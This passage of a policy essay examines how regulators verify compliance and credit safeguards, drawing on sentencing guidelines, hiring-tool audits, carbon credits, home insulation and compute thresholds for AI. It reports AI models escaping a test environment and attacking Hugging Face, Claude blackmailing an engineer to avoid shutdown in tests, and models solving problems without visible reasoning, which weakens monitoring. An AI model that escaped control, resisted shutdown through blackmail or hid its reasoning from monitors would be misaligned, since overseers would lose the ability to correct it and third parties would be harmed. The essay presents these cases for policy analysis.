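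In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent, over the same years in which it failed to reduce pollution. This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, unaudited procedures can work when the company badly wants the result. An AI developer's procedure for preventing the theft of its models would then deserve more trust than its procedure for preventing customers from misusing them.

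### A sentencing discount that courts rarely grant

American criminal law gives companies credit for their compliance procedures, but a court examines those procedures only after something has gone wrong. Under federal sentencing guidelines in force since 1991, a convicted company's fine depends partly on a culpability score, which starts at 5 points. The court adds points for aggravating facts, such as senior managers' involvement, and subtracts 3 if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme when the offence occurred.

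A three-point discount can reduce a fine by 60%. The court multiplies a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offence, by a range that depends on the score. The range is 1.0 to 2.0 at 5 points and 0.4 to 0.8 at 2 points. For a base fine of $10 million, the discount would lower the possible fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

The guidelines require the company to have designed, implemented and enforced the programme so that it is generally effective at preventing and detecting crime. One failure doesn't disqualify the programme, which is sensible, because otherwise no convicted company could qualify for the credit. A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence to the authorities, and usually if senior managers took part in it.

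In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), a review of the guidelines' first 30 years, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reported that only 11 of 4,946 sentenced organisations (about 0.2 per cent) received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. Nearly 90 per cent had no compliance programme.

The Commission's figures cover only companies that were sentenced, so they don't show how often compliance programmes work. Companies with good programmes may commit fewer crimes, and those that do offend may never reach sentencing, because prosecutors also consider the programme when they decide whether to bring charges or settle. Justice Department guidance tells prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. A large company may therefore get most of its reward from the prosecutor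 rather than at sentencing.

The figures show that a company can't count on this credit just because it has a compliance manual. Someone with access to evidence examines the programme in light of a known failure, which is far more demanding than reading a policy in advance. But the examination comes after the crime, and it gives a company little certainty when deciding how much to spend on compliance. Texas's AI defence would work in a similar way if courts interpreted "substantially complies" strictly.

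### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which allows employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though it might still break discrimination law.

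For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from only 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The rule covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, which the city defined narrowly. Roughly, the tool's output has to outweigh every other factor or override a human's conclusion. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies and doesn't have to publish that decision. An outsider therefore can't distinguish between an employer that uses no such tool, one that has decided its tool falls outside the rule, and one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

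The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's enforcement agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Candidates who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain. When the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75 per cent of them. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

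Just as the employer decides on scope, the developer usually decides under AI safety frameworks whether its model has crossed the threshold that triggers a safeguard.

### Scoring AI companies' promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to copy to run the model. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

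Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, did some of that checking from outside. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13 per cent.

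The weakest area was the security of model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. With three indicators per company, the average corresponds to 8 of 48 possible points.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence; the company may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. The researchers acknowledge this, and also note that the commitment on weights made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. The low score on weights is therefore weak evidence of lax security, especially since developers have a strong commercial interest in preventing theft, though it is good evidence that outsiders couldn't tell how secure the weights were.

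Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, describing what they did for each one and what they changed because of it. Reporting the changes would be particularly useful, because a company can score full marks for things it was already doing.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study published in December 2025 by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the documents on which California, New York, Illinois and the EU now rely. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

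Those numbers partly reflect a demanding standard, which SaferAI itself had helped to develop. Nuclear operators have had decades to learn from accidents and measure the reliability of their equipment, while AI developers are still working out how to test for some of the risks. But a company that adopted, for each criterion, the best practice already found in any of the 12 frameworks would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall can't be blamed on the state of the science.

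The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the best practices would have earned 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most described no senior executive responsible for risk. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, which makes it hard to show that a company went too far.

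*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores companies' published frameworks without checking whether the companies follow them. A company that published an excellent framework and ignored it would outscore one with a thin framework and careful staff. The scores measure how much a company has committed to, and therefore how much a law such as SB 53 can enforce.

Some evidence suggests that safety frameworks affect what developers do. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger protections to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Their frameworks call for such precautions. However, the developers reported these protections themselves and might have added them without a framework.

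### Late reports and flexible thresholds

On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models available, without a model card, the document in which developers usually report safety tests. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had tested the model but failed to report the tests, though nobody outside the company could confirm that in July.

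In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a clearer conflict between what a company published and what it did. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that has accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, so this is an accuser's account. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. The company may have believed this, but a numerical limit does little good if the company can decide after the test which models it covers.

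Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. Its framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is plausible but unproven.

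In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, if reaching a threshold triggers a burdensome duty, the people who measure the model have a reason to find that it is below the threshold.

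Anthropic had also published a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed commitments remain in the voluntary policy. An auditor could then find that the company had fully followed its legal framework but learn little about its safeguards. Gallagher therefore argues that audits need minimum standards written by someone other than the companies, much as an independent board writes the accounting rules for American companies.

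### The allegations against OpenAI

The February 2026 dispute over GPT‑5.3‑Codex was about who decides when a safeguard becomes compulsory. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that its framework required protections against a deceptive or disobedient model only if high cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown such autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests, backed by its staff's judgement. OpenAI had written the condition, chosen the tests and judged the result. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

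The question came up again in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the required safeguards were, now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

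Several experts also thought that the models had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI will "halt further development" at that level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that are good enough. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, took this to mean that OpenAI had to put the safeguards in place before continuing. Read literally, the sentence lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, whether or not they are running. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of Critical was vague too. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and promised a technical report.

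OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring that added about 20 per cent to computing costs. The added cost suggests that the monitoring is in use, but it doesn't show how much misconduct the monitoring catches. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model, a level it said required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model within days.

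The Midas Project's next allegation depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September, so the Midas Project counts at least three violations.

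OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The reply seems incomplete because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case it would have failed only to publish them.

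No one has proved any of these alleged breaches of SB 53 in court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its title page. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, which could include SB 53. The state also seeks an injunction, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas a fine would only make its existing methods more expensive.

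The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is accurate, even an attorney general with subpoena power has struggled to find out whether a company followed its procedures.

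The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying the company has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Other labs have reported similar incidents, but that doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

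## Credits for calculated rather than measured effects

Even if California's lawyers established that OpenAI had followed every procedure it published, they wouldn't know how much harm those procedures had prevented. A measure can be in constant use and still achieve far less than its credit assumes, because regulators often calculate the effect instead of measuring it. For plug-in hybrids, they calculated the share of electric driving, which depends on how owners use the car. Home insulation is a clearer example because it is always in use once installed.

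Credits of this kind usually follow one formula:

credit = assumed outcome without the measure − outcome with the measure

The credit is the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the measure, minus the actual outcome. Anyone with a meter can check the outcome, but nobody can observe the baseline. Suppose a company assumes a baseline of 100 and the outcome is 60, so it earns 40 credits. If the true baseline was 66, only 6 of those credits, or 15 per cent, are real.

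An inflated baseline proportionally overstates the effect of weak measures the most. The company set the baseline about 50% too high, but its credit is nearly seven times too large because the whole error of 34 was added to a small real effect. If a stronger measure had cut the outcome to 5, the company would have earned 95 credits, of which 61 would have been real.

### Home insulation in Michigan

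The American government's Weatherization Assistance Program has improved the homes of more than 7 million low-income households for free since 1976. Before the work starts, an auditor enters details of the house into a computer tool, which predicts how much energy each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements whose predicted savings at least cover their cost.

In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) checked those predictions against gas and electricity records in Michigan. They couldn't turn eligible families away to create a control group, so they randomly chose a quarter of about 30,000 households to encourage to apply. Staff knocked on doors, telephoned and helped with the paperwork. About 6 per cent of the encouraged households had their homes improved, compared with less than 1 per cent of the rest.

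Households were chosen at random to get the encouragement, so the researchers could attribute any difference in energy use between the two groups to the extra 5 per cent of improved homes. If the encouraged group as a whole used 1 per cent less energy, for example, those homes must have cut their use by about 20 per cent.

The estimated cut in energy use was about 20 per cent, or 17 million British thermal units a year. That was about 30 per cent of the 56 million the computer tool had predicted, and the work cost roughly twice what the saved energy was worth. The researchers confirmed from job reports that contractors had installed the recommended improvements, so skipped work does not explain the shortfall.

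Families might have used up some of the savings by keeping their homes warmer once heating became cheaper. To find out, surveyors measured indoor temperatures in 688 homes on cold days. The improved homes were about 0.65 °F warmer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The tool also overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25 per cent, but that explains only part of the gap. For a home that used 100 units of gas, the tool would have started from at least 125 and, at the average predicted cut of 46 per cent, forecast a saving of at least 57.5 units. Even 46 per cent of the true figure, or 46 units, is far more than homes saved, so the tool must also have overestimated the effect of the insulation and new furnaces.

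The main objection is that the trial took place after a stimulus law had raised the programme's funding from $450 million a year to almost $5 billion, so hurried or inexperienced contractors may have done poor work. Fowlie and colleagues found no relationship between contractors' experience and the share of predicted savings they achieved, though their measure of experience was imperfect. They also cite a study of a different home-efficiency programme, open to richer households, in which gas savings were 29 per cent of the prediction. This makes the prediction tools a more likely explanation for the shortfall than Michigan's contractors.

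Another defence of the programme is that warmer, drier homes improve health. The US Department of Energy credited a typical home with nearly $5,000 in benefits from avoided deaths. This figure is also calculated. It uses a series of assumptions to convert survey answers about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot into a number of deaths. If the figure were right, it would be a reason to fund the programme, but the energy predictions would still be wrong.

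Predicted savings can also count towards a company's legal duties. Some American utilities face penalties if their efficiency programmes fall short of their targets. Fowlie and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which regulators in 81 per cent of states with significant efficiency programmes used advance engineering estimates to measure savings. A utility in such a state could meet its target even if its customers' meters never showed the predicted savings.

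### Carbon credits

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies and governments buy credits to meet legal limits or voluntary targets. The project's developer estimates what emissions would have been without the project, and an outside auditor checks the paperwork against the scheme's rules. The scheme then issues credits for the difference.

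Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, gathered studies that had compared such projects with something credible, such as similar forest outside the project or the same factory before it joined. They found 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, and used them to estimate:

share of credits that is real = A × (B − P − L) / C

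C is the number of credits issued, B the baseline emissions and P the project's own emissions. L is leakage, the emissions that the project shifts elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next forest. The term A runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the project needed the credits to go ahead. A wind farm that investors would have built anyway scores 0. Few of the studies covered every term, so the researchers used the terms that were available and gave more weight to projects with more credits.

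Of the 972 million credits the projects had received, about 812 million (84 per cent) probably did not represent real reductions.

| Project type | Share of credits that was real | Main problem the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | None detected | Projects appeared viable without the credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | None detected | Owners who already logged less than average joined |
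| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants made more waste gas in order to destroy it |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted too much deforestation |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% | Plants made more waste gas, but the increase was smaller |

The American forest projects resemble the example of 100 and 66. Developers often used the regional average for that type of forest as the baseline. Landowners who had logged less than average for decades could join, beat the baseline without changing anything and sell credits for the difference. An AI rule that compared each developer with the industry average would have the same flaw, because a developer whose customers happened to pose little risk would earn credit even if its safeguards did nothing.

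The chemical plants could influence the baseline directly. Plants in Russia abruptly produced more waste gas when doing so would earn them more credits. Two plants under another scheme produced less waste gas in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it.

Much of the error in cookstove credits came from asking people about their stove and fuel use. In a randomised trial in India, 40 per cent of households that received an efficient stove also kept using the old one, and researchers found no significant fall in firewood use. The method least prone to excess credits measured stove or fuel use with a meter.

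The weakest part of the assessment is its assumption that the Chinese wind farms and American forests achieved no reduction in emissions. Probst and colleagues counted them as zero because studies had found no statistically significant reduction. A study can miss a real effect, so zero is a harsh estimate, and these two project types account for a large part of the shortfall. The assessment also covers only 19 per cent of all the credits that the main schemes have issued. However, it doesn't account for forests that later burn down or reductions that two parties both claim, which would lower the share of credits that represent real reductions.

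The comparison groups are estimates too. Two research teams examined the same 26 projects to reduce deforestation. One estimated that 10.5 per cent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 per cent, and they agreed only moderately on which projects had done well. By either estimate, most of the credits were not real, but a regulator would struggle to set a fair credit for any single project on this evidence.

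### What is known about the effect of AI safeguards

Unlike forest owners, AI developers can build their own baseline. They can train one copy of a model with a safety measure and another without it, then give both the same test.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such comparisons, made at Anthropic. In earlier tests with invented dilemmas, Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, but this reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples included more of the AI's ethical reasoning, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent.

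Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. A legal credit based on the test score would have rewarded Anthropic for an improvement that was mostly specific to the test.

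Training on quite different examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice, carried over better. With about a twenty-eighth as much data, the researchers got the same improvement on the original test and better results on a broader audit. They also trained a model on stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

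These are all test results, mostly from smaller models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has since been less encouraging. In the team's December update, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Some training carries over to new situations, but a developer can't assume that its own will.

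Even an accurate description of the training may not be enough to predict its effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents used in an earlier stage of training.

Test scores are also getting easier to improve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude found training methods that improved benchmark results for all ten kinds of alignment failure it worked on. The article also calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

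There is much less evidence from ordinary use, and little of it shows that a particular safeguard reduced misuse. Bengio and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that important gaps remained in what is known about how well safeguards work in practice. Incidents don't fill those gaps. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that alignment problems were part of the reason its models broke into real computer systems during evaluations, so training had not been enough to prevent the break-ins. But Anthropic had deliberately turned off the cybersecurity safeguards for those evaluations, so the incidents don't show how well the safeguards would have worked.

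A count of blocked requests wouldn't measure how much harm a safety feature prevents either. Some of the people blocked would have failed anyway, and others will rephrase the request or go elsewhere, which is the AI equivalent of leakage. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A commercial image service could block every request for such material, and people could still make it with those modified generators.

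Perset and Fialho Esposito's OECD analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, relied on voluntary reports and found few organisations checking their controls against outcomes. The OECD collects these reports through its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which now has a second version that aims to attract more participants. That should produce more declarations, but regulators will learn little about the controls' effects unless companies start measuring them.

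### Why an AI baseline is hard to set

The Michigan researchers could detect a 20 per cent saving because homes use energy every month and meters record it. The disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent are rare, and some have never happened. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of such a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of going ten years without a disaster would then be about 90 per cent with the safeguard (0.99^10) and 82 per cent without it (0.98^10). Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the safeguard works, even though halving the risk would be extremely valuable.

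Models also change too quickly for anyone to collect a baseline. The Michigan study had at least two years of energy records from before the work, while an AI developer may replace its model within months. Using the old model's record as the baseline can overstate or understate a safety feature's effect. Suppose the old model led to 100 harmful incidents a year, and a more capable successor would lead to 150 without a filter. If a filter holds the number to 90, it prevents 60 incidents, but a regulator using the old baseline would credit only 10.

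A safeguard can weaken even if nobody alters it. Some monitoring depends on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer that reused an older model's effectiveness figure could therefore overstate how much its monitoring catches.

A filter's effect measured at release may also shrink afterwards because attackers look for ways around it, a problem insulation doesn't have. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers invited the public to attack AI models with specially written inputs and collected more than 60,000 successful attacks.

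People who move between services can also distort an experiment's results. Suppose a developer switches on a fraud filter for a random half of its accounts, and each half would otherwise produce 100 frauds. The filter blocks 40 frauds, but the fraudsters open new accounts until they get one without the filter, and succeed there. The developer counts 60 frauds in the half with the filter and 140 in the other. The filter appears to prevent 80 frauds, but the total is still 200, the same as it would have been without the filter.

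For common harms whose perpetrators don't move around so easily, developers could borrow the Michigan design. Business customers can often choose whether to run a developer's filter. The developer could pick some of them at random, help them switch it on, and later compare reports of abuse among all the customers it approached with reports among those it didn't. Nobody would lose any protection. But the developer would need many customers, because in Michigan even the offer of free home improvements and thousands of visits persuaded only about one household in twenty to take part.

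## Declared training compute

Training compute seems much easier to credit fairly than the effect of a safeguard. Measuring a safeguard's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, whereas the developer has records of how many chips it ran and for how long. But the declared figure also determines which developers must assess and limit severe risks, so a low declaration works like a compliance credit.

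### Why laws sort models by compute

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most dangerous models would ideally sort them by what they can do, but testing that requires a finished model. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives three more reasons for using training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, outsiders such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing how the model works, and compute is expensive, so most small developers fall below a threshold.

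Training compute is only loosely related to danger. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models behind the frontier may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argues that it may be the only workable one until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. That is a good argument for light duties such as registration, but a weaker one for restrictions on releasing a model, where the paper calls for a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

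The EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets the European threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that models above it are among the most capable and pose systemic risk. Erben and colleagues estimated that this much computing costs about $7 million and recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would have crossed 10^25 by various dates up to August 2026, and their figures ranged from 25 to 2,007. With so little idea of how many notifications to expect, the Commission would have trouble telling that one was missing.

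A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate training compute before the main training run, so a notice can arrive before the model exists. The notice should give the compute to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider can argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk, but the Commission won't accept planned or existing safeguards as a reason. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company. The safety duties then apply from the moment the model qualified.

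California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. According to Kodama and Chen (2026) in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, SB 53 applies once a developer has begun training a model above this threshold, with stricter duties for developers with large revenues. Their summary lists no duty to report compute, so developers work out for themselves whether the law covers them. New York's RAISE Act will cover the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York now identifies "large" developers by revenue instead of compute. Revenue is harder to understate because accountants and tax authorities also look at it, but it matters only for developers that meet the compute threshold.

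In the EU, providers below the threshold must still record their compute in technical documentation that the Commission can request. Providers of free, open-source models below the threshold are exempt, so a low figure frees them from both the safety duties and the duty to keep a record against which the figure could be checked. The Commission can still demand information from them. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules.

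### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

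6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The other method starts from the hardware. Chips never reach their advertised peak speed for long, because they wait for data and for each other, so the formula includes the share of peak speed achieved, called utilisation. For 16,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 65 days (5.6 million seconds):

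training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (5.6 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

These numbers are close to those for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Erben and colleagues found that the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 for that model, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula must count only the active parameters.

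Suppose the developer in the example declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If it also discloses 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the declared figure is inconsistent with the first formula. If it discloses 16,000 chips and 65 days, the declared figure implies a utilisation of 10 per cent, while language-model training usually achieves 20 to 60 per cent. The developer would have to explain why it paid for so many chips and used so little of their capacity.

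A more careful liar would change both sets of numbers so that they agree. A claim of 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and 4,000 chips gives 9 × 10^24 by either method. Comparing the two estimates catches only inconsistent reports, so the regulator needs at least one of the inputs from someone other than the developer to catch a consistent false report.

The comparison also misses small understatements, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. The Commission allows for some of this uncertainty by accepting a 30 per cent margin, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it gives a developer near the threshold some room to choose assumptions that lower its estimate. For example, chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit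 numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit peak speed in the formula would roughly halve its count.

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates. The Commission's guidelines let providers use either method, or another one, so a regulator may have to ask for the second estimate before it can compare the two.

### What an honest count can leave out

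Two honest developers could still calculate different training compute for the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that ambiguous accounting rules let developers game the thresholds, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes policy fixes for similar problems. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but its guidelines make several exceptions.

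| What the computing was for | Counted towards the EU threshold? |
|---|---|
| The main training run, and later training by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the provider merges into the final one | Yes |
| Training a larger model from which the final one learns | No |
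| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Failed experiments whose results the provider discards | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, but the developer may discard most of the output, so producing the data can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates ten samples for each one the developer keeps. Producing 1 trillion tokens of training data then takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training a model of the same size on them takes 2.4 × 10^24.

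Public synthetic data is exempt because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public text. The exemption also seems to let a developer near the threshold publish its synthetic data and leave out the larger of those two numbers. Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate synthetic data, partly because the same data can train many models, though they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

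Distillation is probably the larger gap. A small model trained to imitate a large one can acquire much of its ability, but the small model's count excludes the compute the developer used to train the large one. New York's original text covered models distilled from frontier models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law follows California's definition, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) mentions no rule on distilled models in its account of that definition.

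One argument for the exclusion is that adding the large model's compute to that of every small model derived from it would subject many fairly weak models to the heaviest duties. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its compute. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given the criteria for such designations a lower priority.

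California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula based on parameters and tokens can miss much of this work, because attempts use compute even when the model learns nothing from them. A count of chip time includes those attempts.

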